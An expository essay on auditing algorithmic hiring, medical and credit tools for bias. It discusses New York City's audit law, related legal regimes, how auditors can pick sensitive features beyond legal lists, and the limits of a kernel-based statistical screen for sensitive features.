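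There is a decent statistical reason to exclude a small category, because a single decision can change its ratio considerably. The tool selected seven of the 17 women, and selecting one more would have raised their ratio to 0.90. The auditor also has to justify the exclusion and publish the category's number of applicants and selection rate, so a reader can calculate the missing ratio. Still, Gerchick and colleagues found that the same groups frequently went without ratios, namely Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders, and American Indians and Alaska Natives.

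People whose sex or race is unknown are a bigger gap, because the agency forbids auditors to guess either with software. If the 250 such people in the city's example were all Black and the tool had rejected every one, the selection rate for Black applicants would fall from 44% to 27% (170 of 640), and their impact ratio from 0.84 to 0.51. Gerchick and colleagues ran this calculation on real audits and found that 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. They recognise that the missing people are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the figure was 28%.

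### Whether anyone complies

Gerchick and colleagues spent more than a year looking for audits and found 116, in 44 reports published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, although more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report.

That doesn't prove the rest broke the law, which may not cover much of this software. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human discretion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the city takes this to mean the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. An employer can decide for itself that a manager's opinion counts for more than the tool's output, and so publish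 nothing.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". The city had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. When the staff made test calls about automated hiring tools to the city's complaints line, 75% never reached the right agency. The agency has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

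Enforcement may now become stricter. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning that the law firm WilmerHale sent its clients in November, describes an agency with a bigger budget, more staff, a new research division and a commissioner who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Even perfect enforcement would only ensure that employers do the audit, publish it and notify applicants. The law doesn't require employers to act on a bad result, and the agency passes complaints of discrimination to the city's Commission on Human Rights. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one impact ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits they collected.

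### The law in late 2026

The lists in US federal law haven't changed, but the federal government has become much less concerned with unintended disparities. Knappenberger (2026) reported in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* that the Justice Department's June 2026 opinion against the EEOC's guidelines would restrict liability to practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. The opinion would also make disparities easier to defend, because an employer would only have to show that a practice was rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose, and the department would presume that aptitude tests and background checks are job-related.

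The opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind courts. Disparate impact means liability for unjustified gaps without proof of intent. Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991, and rejected applicants can still sue under it. The law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson argue that the department has mischaracterised how the doctrine works and misread the statute, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). Until a court settles the point, an American auditor can still take race and sex from Title VII, but can't assume that a federal agency will act on an impact ratio of 0.7.

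Since January 1, 2026, Illinois has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice that they use it (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). The ban applies to all the characteristics in the state's Human Rights Act, including age, disability and marital status, and it specifically forbids using postcodes as a proxy for them. Employers in Illinois therefore have more features to consider than those in New York, but they have more freedom in how to check them because Illinois doesn't prescribe an audit. California also applies its own discrimination law to automated hiring, and Connecticut has passed a broad AI law.

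In the EU, auditors often have difficulty getting data on some sensitive features because privacy law puts extra restrictions on "special categories" of personal data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not among them, so an auditor can compare women with men under the ordinary rules but needs a specific exception to compare ethnic groups.

The AI Act of 2024 created such an exception for the developers of high-risk systems, which include hiring tools. They may process special categories of data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, provided that other data, such as synthetic data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the data and delete it afterwards. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 extended the exception to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them. It also postponed the main duties for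 high-risk systems until December 2027. The Act has no list of features of its own. It requires developers to look for bias that could lead to discrimination under EU law, so the auditor still has to rely on the directives and their closed lists.

### How good a starting point the lists are

An auditor who uses a legal list doesn't have to claim any moral authority, because elected legislators chose the features. But employers and software companies can lobby those legislators, and if Groves and colleagues are right, such lobbying is partly why New York audits don't report results for disability.

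Fixed lists also make audits comparable. Gerchick and colleagues could combine the work of 11 auditors because the law required them all to use the same categories. In the combined results, every ratio below 0.8 came from comparing groups by race or by race and sex together, and none came from comparing the sexes alone.

A fixed list also makes an audit harder to manipulate, because an employer whose tool shows racial disparities can't drop race from a New York audit. But the employer may still be able to influence the data. Some of the audits in the sample used "test data" instead of data from real applicants, and in one case the auditor had produced the scores with a random number generator. Another set of test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate. Auditors also disagreed about which group to use for comparison, and 54% of the audits contained an impact ratio above 1, which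 is impossible under the city's definition.

The first argument against using legal lists is that they differ so much from place to place. A company could sell the invented tool in Copenhagen, London and New York, have it audited using each city's list, and never find out how it treats people of different weights or castes. The auditor could combine all the lists, but would then need data on every feature in them.

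Legal lists also change slowly. Title VII dates from 1964, and the US Supreme Court decided only in 2020 that its ban on sex discrimination protects gay and transgender workers. An auditor who waited for that ruling would have ignored sexual orientation for decades after there were obvious reasons to examine it.

The remaining objection is that legislators had human decision-makers in mind. They listed traits that people notice in one another and hold prejudices about, while a model can treat applicants differently because of their browser. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, answers part of this objection in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She accepts that nobody in 1964 imagined a machine scoring a résumé, but argues that the law still applies the right standard to any screening device, which is whether it measures what the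 job requires. That standard works as well for software as for a written test. Under Title VII, however, an employer has to show that a tool meets it only after someone shows a disparity along a listed characteristic. An applicant rejected because of her browser can't demand this evidence unless she can show that browser choice correlates with race, sex or something else on the list.

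## Adding features that the legal lists leave out

Career gaps don't appear in the EU's employment directives, the UK's Equality Act or the main American employment statutes. Suppose that 400 of the 2,000 applicants in the invented audit have a career gap of more than six months, and that the tool selects 80 of them (20%) and 720 of the other 1,600 (45%). The impact ratio is 20% ÷ 45%, or 0.44, well under the 0.8 threshold. The tool still selects 400 women and 400 men, and 400 people from each racial group, so the audit by sex and race passes with ratios of 1.0.

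A comparison of women and men can miss a penalty for career gaps, even though mothers often take time out of work. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 women and 100 of 1,000 men have a gap. The tool selects 20% of the people with a gap, which makes 60 women and 20 men. It also selects 340 of the 700 women without a gap (49%) and 380 of the 900 men without one (42%). The higher rate for women without a gap offsets the larger number of women with one, so the tool selects 400 women and 400 men. A woman who spent two years at home with a child is still less than half as likely to be selected as a woman without a gap.

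Some employers deliberately reject people with career gaps. In an interview in Harvard Gazette's *new study says hidden workers are being excluded* (2021), the Harvard researcher Joseph Fuller said that half of US companies filtered out applicants who had been out of work for the last six months or had an earlier gap of more than six months. An employer could defend such a filter by showing that these applicants do the job less well, but there seems to be no good evidence on whether they do. *BiasLab* (2026), a framework for measuring bias in language models, cites research that found wage penalties of up to 31% for mothers who return to work, but lower pay doesn't show that they perform worse. It reports no known published study that directly establishes whether people with gaps perform as well as others once hired. The ratio of 0.44 for career gaps therefore needs an explanation, and an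 auditor who kept to the legal lists would not look for one.

### What fairness researchers compare

Healthcare provides the best evidence on which features researchers leave out. *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) reviewed 73 papers on fairness in medical AI from 2020 to 2024 and recorded how each one divided patients into groups. Sixty-six papers (90%) used demographic features, mostly sex (49 papers), race or ethnicity (47) and age (26). Only 14 (19%) used socioeconomic features such as income or type of insurance. Ten (14%) used clinical features such as a second disease or the size of a tumour, and four (5%) used institutional ones such as the make of a scanner. Some papers used more than one kind of feature. None used disability, even though European, British and American law all protect it.

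The review covers a single medical database, and its search required the phrase "bias mitigation", so it will have missed papers that described the same work in other words. It also counts what researchers examined, so it can't show how disabled patients fared.

The same researchers then studied three tools that Stanford Health Care was considering. LabAlert predicts whether a patient's next laboratory result will be stable, so doctors can skip tests of little value. HeartRead checks electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, for signs of a rare thickening of the heart muscle. SendOff predicts which patients will be readmitted to hospital within 30 days, so staff can give them extra help when they leave. The researchers spoke to 28 patients, clinicians and developers, 20 individually and eight in two focus groups. They asked, among other things, whether a tool might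 harm some people more than others, and identified 11 groups at risk.

Most of these groups are not on any legal list. One clinician worried about patients who have had internal bleeding and are going back on a blood thinner. Their blood counts may have been stable for days, so LabAlert could advise against another test just when the doctor needs one. A HeartRead developer said one pattern on an electrocardiogram suggests heart disease in someone of northern European descent but can be normal in a young Black athlete. For SendOff, a clinician and a group of patients named people with limited English, who may return to hospital because they misunderstood the instructions they took home. None of the 73 papers had compared patients by their command of English.

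These are informed suspicions, because the researchers didn't measure how the tools performed for the 11 groups. The closest they have to a result is a developer's remark that earlier versions of SendOff had done worse for several kinds of patient, including frail people and people with diabetes. Mahamadou and colleagues suggest that purely data-driven methods would miss essential disparities, but their evidence doesn't show this, since they didn't try any such method on the three tools.

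### A breast-screening system that did well by race

For measured results, they cite a breast screening study that shares an author with their own. *Subgroup Performance of a Commercial Digital Breast Tomosynthesis Model* (Brown-Mulry, Isaac and colleagues, 2025) tested a system made by Lunit, a South Korean company. The US Food and Drug Administration cleared the system in 2023, and 44 sites in 16 countries use it. The system reads three-dimensional mammograms and scores each exam from 0 to 1, with 0.1 as the threshold for flagging a possible cancer.

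The researchers ran the system on about 163,000 past screening exams of 59,358 women at four hospitals in the Emory Healthcare network. In 1,368 of these exams, radiologists had seen something abnormal and follow-up confirmed a cancer. The system flagged 1,002 of the 1,368, a true positive rate of 73%. The table below compares true positive rates between groups for five features and divides the lower rate by the higher, as an impact ratio does with selection rates. The race row compares the two largest groups.

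| Feature | Higher true positive rate | Lower true positive rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | White women, 77% | Black women, 71% | 0.92 |
| Age | 75 and over, 81% | Under 50, 71% | 0.88 |
| Breast density | Scattered dense tissue, 77% | Extremely dense, 62% | 0.81 |
| Finding on the image | Mass, 85% | Calcification, 66% | 0.78 |
| Type of cancer | Invasive, 83% | Non-invasive, 55% | 0.66 |

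The system's performance looks fairly even when compared only by race and age. But it missed 206 of the 454 non-invasive cancers, which haven't yet spread into surrounding tissue. Brown-Mulry and colleagues suspect it missed them because such cancers tend to appear as calcifications, tiny deposits of calcium that three-dimensional mammograms may show poorly. The figure for extremely dense breasts is much less certain because it is based on 51 cancers, and the true rate could plausibly be from 49% to 76%.

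The system raised a false alarm for 12% of the cancer-free exams of women aged 75 and over, compared with 5% for women under 50. With so many exams, chance can't explain that difference, yet the researchers report no statistically significant difference by race, ethnicity or age. Their claim about age better fits another measure, the probability that the system scores a random exam with cancer above a random exam without it, which was between 0.91 and 0.93 in every age group. So even for age, which is on the usual list of features, the conclusion depended on which measure the researchers emphasised.

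Lunit helped pay for the study and employed three of its authors. A company has little reason to exaggerate how many cancers its own product misses, so I trust those figures more than the reassuring findings about demographics.

Auditing more features doesn't always reveal a disparity. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a British study, compared an AI system with the first human reader of each mammogram and found no notable differences by age, ethnicity, breast density or the deprivation of the area where a woman lived. But this comparison doesn't show whether the AI works equally well for every group. If dense tissue makes cancers hard to see for both the software and the radiologist, the AI can match the radiologist in every group and still miss more cancers in dense breasts.

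### Where to look for candidates

An auditor can start by going through the tool's parts and asking how each could go wrong and for whom. Suppose the hiring tool measures each applicant's experience from the dates on a CV. If it counts the months since the last job, a nurse with 15 years' experience who has just spent two years caring for a parent will score badly. The model learns from managers' ratings of past employees, so if the company has rarely hired anyone with a career gap, it has had few such cases to learn from. If the tool also sets a timed test, people reading in their second language may run out of time. The auditor can therefore identify career gaps and first language as candidate features before computing any rates.

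Medical researchers have found candidates in much the same way. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* divides 24,427 mammograms by whether the woman had had breast surgery or had a marker clip left in place after a biopsy. About a fifth had one or the other. Both can change how an image looks, so they might cause the software to make mistakes. In *Breast area affects the performance of a commercial artificial intelligence algorithm*, Barre, Ren and colleagues (2026) examined breast area, which does not indicate whether a woman has cancer. Legal lists of protected features will not include breast area, but someone thinking about how software processes an image might decide to test it.

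This exercise depends on how much the auditor knows, so the next step is to talk to people who use the tool and people it is used to judge. Asking them what could go wrong probably works better than asking for a list of groups. The clinician who worried about blood thinners described a sequence of events on a ward, and the group could be identified from that. Mahamadou and colleagues quote a technical director from an earlier study of developers, who said the right comparison for essay-grading software might be between native speakers and everyone else.

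Complaints can reveal problems that nobody foresaw, but only after the tool has done some harm. An engineer in the same earlier study said that you learn about fairness issues "if someone raises hell online". An employer can do better by reading the complaints it receives and noting what each person says about their situation. If six of 40 rejected applicants mention time out of work, career gaps belong among the candidate features. Having few complaints is weak evidence that the tool is fair, because most rejected applicants don't know what counted against them. Mahamadou and colleagues also recommend "bias bounties", rewards for outsiders who find such failures. Software can also search for badly served groups without anyone suggesting them first.

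An auditor can sometimes test a candidate feature without data on real applicants. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) describes a test of 12 language models on 40 job descriptions, in which the researchers altered the gender, race and educational background that each résumé suggested. An auditor with access to the hiring tool could test career gaps the same way, by submitting pairs of résumés that are identical except for a two-year gap in one of them. This would show whether the tool reacts to a gap, but not how many real applicants lose an interview because of it.

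### What people choose when someone asks them

Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026), in *I think this is fair*, asked people who had no expertise in AI but might one day apply for a loan to choose the features. The researchers trained a simple model to predict who had good credit, using a well-known dataset of 1,000 German borrowers with 20 recorded features. Each participant spent nearly two hours with a researcher, choosing the features that mattered for judging whether the model was fair, ranking them, and then deciding how to measure fairness for each.

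According to earlier research cited in the study, experts who use this dataset often select just three features: age, gender and whether the borrower is a foreign worker. The 26 participants in the analysis chose six on average, and together they chose all of the 20 features except the size of the loan.

| Feature | Participants who chose it (of 26) |
|---|---|
| Gender | 21 |
| Foreign worker | 21 |
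| Age | 20 |
| Telephone | 15 |
| Number of dependents | 12 |
| Purpose of the loan | 10 |

Participants gave reasons for their less familiar choices. One thought it "just nonsense" that a telephone number should affect anyone's credit. Another chose the purpose of the loan because they thought a bank shouldn't judge whether one purpose is better than another. Sixteen people said features such as age and gender had nothing to do with repaying a loan, and 12 objected to discrimination based on inherent traits or social labels.

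The participants also disagreed a good deal. Five left out gender, and eight ranked something other than age, gender or foreign-worker status first. One participant chose a single feature and another chose 11. Ten of the 26 changed their rankings after working through the fairness metrics, so an auditor who asked only once, before that step, would have recorded some opinions that later changed. None of the participants chose equal selection rates, the idea behind the impact ratio, as a measure of fairness.

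People probably disagreed more than the study's results show. Luo and colleagues recruited 30 people but left four out of the analysis, because those four thought fairness meant judging borrowers on their ability to repay and cared about what went into the model rather than about its results for different groups. Leaving them out was reasonable in a study of how people assess outcomes, but an auditor who consults the public will meet people who hold this view and can't exclude them.

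The participants could also choose only from the 20 features on the screen. They could not choose religion or disability, for example, because the dataset has no column for either. The study therefore shows how people choose from a list that someone else has drawn up. Interviews that start without a list, as the Stanford ones did, are a better way to find features that nobody has recorded.

When people disagree about which features are sensitive, an auditor can keep the ones most people choose. In the credit study, that would mean keeping gender, foreign-worker status, age and telephone, and dropping dependents. Another method is to have people negotiate. In *EARN Fairness*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people individually about how to measure fairness, then put them in teams to negotiate a shared choice. An auditor could use that procedure to choose features, although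 the researchers warn in their later credit study that negotiation can end in deadlock and is hard to do with large numbers of people.

I think both methods are wrong for listing candidates. A decision that binds everyone needs a majority, but adding one more comparison to an audit has very little effect on the other groups. At Stanford, a single clinician raised the problem with dialysis patients, and a single developer suggested the young Black athletes. A vote would very likely have excluded both groups. It makes more sense to accept a candidate from anyone who can explain how the harm would happen, and to negotiate only over which to test first if there isn't time for all of them.

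### Objections to a longer list

A fair criticism of this approach is that there is always another feature to add. Brown-Mulry and colleagues combined race, ethnicity, breast density, cancer type and four kinds of finding, and their 1,368 cancers fell into 215 combinations. With finer descriptions of the findings, nearly every cancer would have been in a group of its own. Results for small groups are also unreliable. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* reports results for 29 subgroups, and 25 of them contained fewer than 300 women with cancer. On Siemens X-ray machines, screening with the AI detected 5.7 percentage points fewer of the cancers than screening without it, but the group had only 35 cancers, so the difference was two women.

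This is a good reason not to test every feature on file, but it doesn't do much to justify stopping at the legal lists, which are only one way to narrow countless possible features to a manageable number. The Stanford interviews produced 11 groups across three tools, and an auditor could examine that many if the hospital had recorded who belonged to each.

A harder objection is that some of these gaps are product faults and have nothing to do with justice. If software performs poorly on images from Siemens scanners, an engineer should fix it, but it seems odd to say that the software discriminates against patients who happened to be scanned on one. None of the moral accounts of discrimination would treat these patients as a group, since they share no history or social standing and most don't know who made the scanner.

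When a model performs worse on images from certain scanners, the problem is often only one of accuracy, but it can also be one of fairness if some groups of patients are scanned on those machines more than others. If a hospital network keeps its oldest scanners in its poorest district, a model that misreads their images puts poorer patients at a disadvantage, and an auditor who never looked at scanners would have trouble finding the cause. The auditor should therefore check who is in the badly served group before deciding which kind of problem it is.

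Breast density shows how difficult that can be. Woo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, trained a model to tell normal from suspicious patches of a mammogram and tested it on 13,390 patches. Compared with patches from the fattiest breasts, the risk of a false positive was 1.9 times as high for dense tissue and 2.5 times as high for extremely dense tissue. Once the researchers took density into account, neither race nor age was a significant predictor of false positives. (Some of the gaps that disappeared may never have been real. The initial comparisons ran a standard significance test on 200 resamples of the same test data, which can make a trivial difference look significant.)

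Race should stay on the list even when density is added, because density varies by race, as Woo and colleagues point out. It also declines with age. If dense breasts are more common in one group, more women in that group will get false alarms, even if a regression finds that their race had no separate effect. The adjusted figures help an engineer find the fault, but the unadjusted figures are needed to show which groups it affects most. Repairing the fault might not close the gap between groups. Mahamadou and colleagues write that better performance in dense breasts reduced disparities for Black patients, and they cite both breast-screening studies, but neither study tested such a repair.

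Interviews raise a different problem because their results depend on who gets invited. Stanford found its patients through a programme for people who volunteer to advise the hospital, and someone who speaks little English or has nowhere to live is probably less likely to join. The patients named both groups anyway, so people can speak up for others, but nobody's list included deaf or blind patients, who might have just as much trouble with discharge instructions. In the credit study, 29 of the 30 recruits had a university degree and only one was over 50.

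An employer that wanted a short list of sensitive features could invite contented employees and nobody the tool had rejected. An auditor can't remove the problem entirely, but can reduce it by going through the tool's parts and reading complaints, since neither depends on who was invited. The audit should also say whom the auditor consulted and how they were recruited, so that readers can see who was missing.

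### A test for adding a feature

These arguments suggest four questions to ask about a candidate:

1. Can anyone explain, in a sentence or two, how the tool could treat these people worse?
2. Would they lose something serious, such as a job or an early diagnosis?
3. Would a gap need explaining, or is the feature itself a qualification that the task plainly requires?
4. Can the auditor identify enough of these people to measure a difference?

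A feature belongs on the list if there is a plausible way for the tool to fail, a serious loss and no plain justification. If the only thing missing is data, the auditor should name the feature in the audit as an untested risk. For the hiring tool, the answers might look like this:

| Feature | How the tool could fail | Plainly a qualification? | Data | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career gap | It counts months since the last job | No | 400 applicants | Add |
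| First language | It sets a timed test in English | No, unless the job needs fast reading | Not recorded | Report as untested |
| Browser | The application form passes it to the model | No | In the server logs | Add |
| Years of experience | It rewards them directly | Yes, for a skilled job | 2,000 applicants | Leave out, but compare ages |
| Dog ownership | Nobody can suggest a way | No | Not recorded | Leave out |

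Every row involves the same serious loss, since each of these applicants could miss out on an interview. In breast screening, density easily passes the test because radiologists already record it, dense tissue can hide a cancer, and a hospital could arrange a second look at those images. The audit would list the Siemens machines as untested because their data include only 35 cancers.

The test applies only to adding features. It doesn't justify dropping disability, or any other legally protected feature, even if the job seems to explain the gap. The job may explain only part of it, as in the warehouse example.

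Two careful auditors could still disagree. One might say that a long career gap makes a software engineer's knowledge out of date, so the gap is clearly a matter of qualification. The other could reply that the employer should test the knowledge instead of guessing at it from dates. The first view isn't foolish, but I find the second more convincing because so little is known about how people with gaps perform.

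Reporting a feature as untested also shows the organisation what data to collect before the next audit. Mahamadou and colleagues recommend that hospitals start recording whether a patient used an interpreter, which language they want their discharge instructions in, and whether they have stable housing. An employer could add an optional question about first language to its application form, keep the answers from the tool, and report selection rates by first language a year later.

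## Screening features by their statistical link to the outcome

Interviews and complaints identify candidate features one at a time, while an employer's files may hold hundreds of columns. In 2023, Pelegrina and colleagues proposed a statistical screen that searches the columns automatically. It uses the disparity standard, under which a feature is sensitive if it leads to unequal outcomes, so race can be sensitive in one dataset and not in another.

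The screen uses only the training data, because training a complicated model and comparing its errors between groups can take a lot of time and computing power. A model relies on whatever helps predict the label, so if a feature helps a lot, the model will probably produce different results for the groups that the feature separates.

### How the screen works

The screen needs a table of past cases with one row per person, one column per feature and a column for the yes-or-no label. The screen has five steps.

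1. **Encode the categories.** Replace a feature such as race with one yes-or-no column per category ("white or not", "black or not"). Numbers such as weekly working hours stay as they are.
2. **Build the kernel matrices.** A kernel is a formula for how similar two values are. Apply it to every pair of people and write the results in a square table, the kernel matrix. Each column gets one, and so does the label.
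3. **Measure the dependence** between each column and the label with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC).
4. **Normalise the result**, so that columns with different scales become comparable. The normalised score has the name NOCCO, for normalised cross-covariance operator.
5. **Compare each score with the median** of all the features' scores. A feature with several categories gets the highest score among its columns. It counts as sensitive if its score is at least the median and somebody has marked it as a candidate.

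The main experiments use the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which equals 1 when two people have the same value and falls as their values move apart. For values a and b and n people, it is:

K(a, b) = e^(−(a − b)² ÷ n)

A simpler choice is the linear kernel, K(a, b) = a × b. With K_x as the feature's kernel matrix and K_y as the label's, the criterion is:

HSIC(x, y) = tr(K_x H K_y H) ÷ (n − 1)²

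H is the centring matrix, which subtracts the average from every row and column, and tr (the trace) is the sum of the diagonal. The formula centres both tables, multiplies them cell by cell, adds up the products and divides by (n − 1)². The result is large when people who are alike on the feature also tend to be alike on the label.

Liu and Ruan (2024) explain in *On the Limitation of Kernel Dependence Maximization for Feature Selection* that, with suitable kernels, HSIC is zero only if the feature and the label are independent. Ordinary correlation lacks this property. If an employer rejects its youngest and oldest applicants, the correlation between age and selection can be close to zero even though selection depends strongly on age.

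The normalised score is:

NOCCO(x, y) = tr(R_x R_y), where R_x = H K_x H (H K_x H + nεI)⁻¹

R_y has the same form, I is the identity matrix, and ε is a tiny constant, such as 0.000001, that ensures the inverse exists. The score runs from 0, which means no dependence, to 1.

For example, an employer rejects both applicants who have a career gap and selects one of the two who don't. Written as ones and zeros, the gap column is 1, 1, 0, 0 and the selection column is 0, 0, 1, 0. Subtracting each column's average gives 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.25, −0.25, 0.75, −0.25. The products of the paired values add up to −0.5, which squares to 0.25. With the linear kernel, HSIC is 0.25 ÷ 3², or 0.028. NOCCO divides the same 0.25 by the sums of squares of the two centered columns, 1 and 0.75, which gives 0.33.

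### Results on four datasets

Pelegrina and colleagues ran the screen on four datasets that fairness researchers often use. They then trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to see whether high scores went with unequal results. For each group they measured the gaps in false positive rates and true positive rates, the sum of those two gaps, and the gap in overall accuracy.

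| Dataset | What the label records | Features | Median score | Passed | Did not pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | Earning over $50,000 a year | 12 | 0.0642 | Marital status, relationship | Race, sex, age |
| COMPAS | Another arrest within two years | 8 | 0.0390 | Race, age | Sex |
| Law school | Passing the bar exam | 11 | 0.0635 | Race | Sex |
| Taiwanese credit | Default in the next month | 23 | 0.2789 | None | Sex, education, marriage |

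The Adult data come from a 1994 US census, and researchers usually compare its 45,222 people by age, race and sex. Marital status had the highest score. The "relationship" feature records a person's place in the household, and one of its values, "husband", also shows that the person is a man. Race scored very low, and the forest's errors differed very little by race.

The literature usually treats race and sex as sensitive in COMPAS, a dataset of 6,167 criminal defendants. Race passed the screen when African Americans were compared with everyone else. Age also passed, with defendants over 45 standing out, but sex did not. In the law school data, the gaps were large by race and very small by sex. In the Taiwanese credit data, none of the usual features came near the median, and most of the error gaps were below 10 percentage points. Whether 10 points is small is debatable, but the default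 labels are fairly even between men and women. According to Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, 24.2% of the men and 20.8% of the women defaulted.

In all four datasets, features with higher scores had larger error gaps. A plausible reason is that when one group has the label more often, an imperfect model tends to predict it more often for everyone in that group, which raises both the group's true positives and its false positives.

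The results hardly changed when the researchers switched to the linear kernel, but this is weaker support for them than it seems. When a column has only two values, the centred RBF matrix is a multiple of the centred linear one, and normalising removes the multiple, apart from the effect of ε. Race, sex and marital status all enter the screen as two-valued columns, so the two kernels were bound to give nearly the same results for these features.

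### The judgements that remain

In these experiments, the researchers mostly followed earlier studies in choosing candidate features. The law school data include family income, but the researchers considered only race and sex, so the experiments did not test whether the screen would have flagged income.

Education shows how much the result depends on which features researchers mark as sensitive. In the Adult data, education and weekly working hours both scored above the median, so both would count as sensitive on the disparity standard alone. Pelegrina and colleagues excluded them because they thought splitting people by either raised no fairness concern. In the Taiwanese data, however, they treated education as sensitive. Perhaps education is a fair reason for a difference in income and a doubtful one for a difference in credit, but that is a moral argument, and the scores provide no evidence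 for it.

The median is also a problematic threshold because at least half of the features always reach it, however weak all the links are, and because it depends on which other features are in the dataset. Of the 23 features in the Taiwanese data, 18 are monthly records of repayment status, bills and payments, so sex would have had to score at least as high as at least seven of those records to reach the median.

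If the bank had instead kept one summary of each customer's payments, the table would have six features: the summary, the credit limit, sex, education, marriage and age. At least three of the six must reach the median, and only two are financial, so at least one of the four demographic features would have passed, even with the same customers and labels. A developer who wanted a clean result could therefore split its financial records into more columns.

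Pelegrina and colleagues say that other thresholds are possible. A fixed threshold would avoid this problem, but someone would still have to choose it. *From Laws to Algorithms Detecting Unfairness in Machine Learning Models* (2024) makes a related point about fairness metrics, warning that developers who choose the definitions take over power that belongs to judges and regulators.

The algorithm also labels the category with the highest score as the harmed group. Because the score has no sign, that category may be the one that does best. For race in the Adult data, the algorithm selected white people with the RBF kernel and black people with the linear kernel. As the researchers explain, the two comparisons are nearly the same because fewer than 5% of the people belong to any other category. But white people have higher incomes in these data, so calling them the harmed group would be wrong.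 An auditor has to look at the rates to see who is worse off.

### Why small groups score low

For a yes-or-no feature and the linear kernel, the matrices reduce to something simple. *Learning Representations for Independence Testing* (2024) notes that HSIC is then the squared size of the ordinary covariance. If p is the group's share of the people and d is the difference between its rate and everyone else's, the covariance is p(1 − p)d. Normalising divides its square by the variance of the feature, p(1 − p), and by the variance of the label, Var(y). That leaves:

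score ≈ p(1 − p)d² ÷ Var(y)

This is the square of the ordinary correlation. It depends on the gap in rates between the two groups and on p(1 − p), where p is one group's share of the people. That product is 0.25 when the groups are equal in size and 0.0196 when one group has 2% of the people.

In the invented audit, the tool's 800 past selections can serve as labels. The overall selection rate is 40%, so Var(y) is 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24. The 400 applicants with a career gap make up 20% of all applicants, and their selection rate is 25 points lower than the others'. Career gap therefore scores 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.25² ÷ 0.24, or about 0.042, and sex scores 0.

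If the tool never selects anyone from a group of 40 applicants, 2% of the total, the score is only 0.0136. Two equal halves of the applicant pool with selection rates of 34% and 46% get a higher score, 0.015, although the gap between them is only 12 percentage points.

| Comparison | Share of people in the lower group | Rates | Ratio | Approximate score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career gap and no gap | 20% | 20% and 45% | 0.44 | 0.042 |
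| Women and men | 50% | 40% and 40% | 1.0 | 0 |
| A group never selected | 2% | 0% and 41% | 0 | 0.014 |
| Two equal halves | 50% | 34% and 46% | 0.74 | 0.015 |
| Women and men, Adult income | 33% | 11% and 30% | 0.36 | 0.046 |
| Non-white and white, Adult income | 14% | 15% and 25% | 0.60 | 0.007 |

The lowest of the four medians was 0.0390. If the tool selected 40% of the 2,000 applicants overall but nobody from a particular group, that group would need about 111 applicants to reach this median. Disabled people, religious minorities and several ethnic groups can easily be smaller than that in an employer's records.

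The two Adult rows are based on *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (Besse, del Barrio and colleagues, 2020), which compares groups' rates of high income in the labels the way an impact ratio compares selection rates. The rate for women was 0.36 times the rate for men, and the rate for non-white people was 0.60 times the rate for white people. Both ratios are far below 0.8. Yet neither sex nor race passed the screen, and Pelegrina and colleagues concluded that race would not lead to disparate results in this problem.

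The conflict is partly about which outcomes to measure. All four of the gaps they measured concern errors or accuracy, not how often each group gets the favourable prediction. A lender using such a model could make mistakes at similar rates for both racial groups and still turn down a far larger share of non-white applicants. Besse and colleagues measured how often each group got the favourable prediction in four trained models, and found that every model widened the gap between women and men. Leaving sex out of the inputs barely changed this. They found the disparity by ethnic origin less severe, but a ratio of 0.60 does not justify leaving race out of an audit.

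Researchers developed scores weighted by group size to select features that help a model predict. The weighting suits that purpose, because a feature that separates out only 2% of people can't improve predictions much overall. An audit is meant to find unfair treatment, so it matters that the tool rejects all 40 of those applicants, even though their group is small.

An auditor can fix most of this by reporting the group's size and the two rates beside each score. For a yes-or-no feature, the rates alone are enough, and calculating them doesn't require a kernel.

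### What the labels can hide

The screen compares groups by their labels, while an audit compares them by a tool's decisions, so groups can differ in one and not the other. Suppose the label is a manager's rating, and people with career gaps get ratings as good as anyone else's. Career gaps would score 0 on the screen, but a hiring tool could still penalise people who have them because of how it counts months of experience.

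A model's error rates can also differ between groups that have the same share of positive labels. In the earlier example of two groups of 100 applicants, half of each group would do the job well, so the score is 0, but the true positive rates were 60% and 40%. A low score therefore can't show that a model will treat two groups alike.

Biased labels also make the score harder to interpret. The COMPAS label records whether the police arrested someone again, not whether the person committed another crime. If officers watch some neighbourhoods more closely, residents there will have more arrests for the same behaviour. The screen would then probably flag race, and rightly, but the score can't distinguish a difference in behaviour from one in policing.

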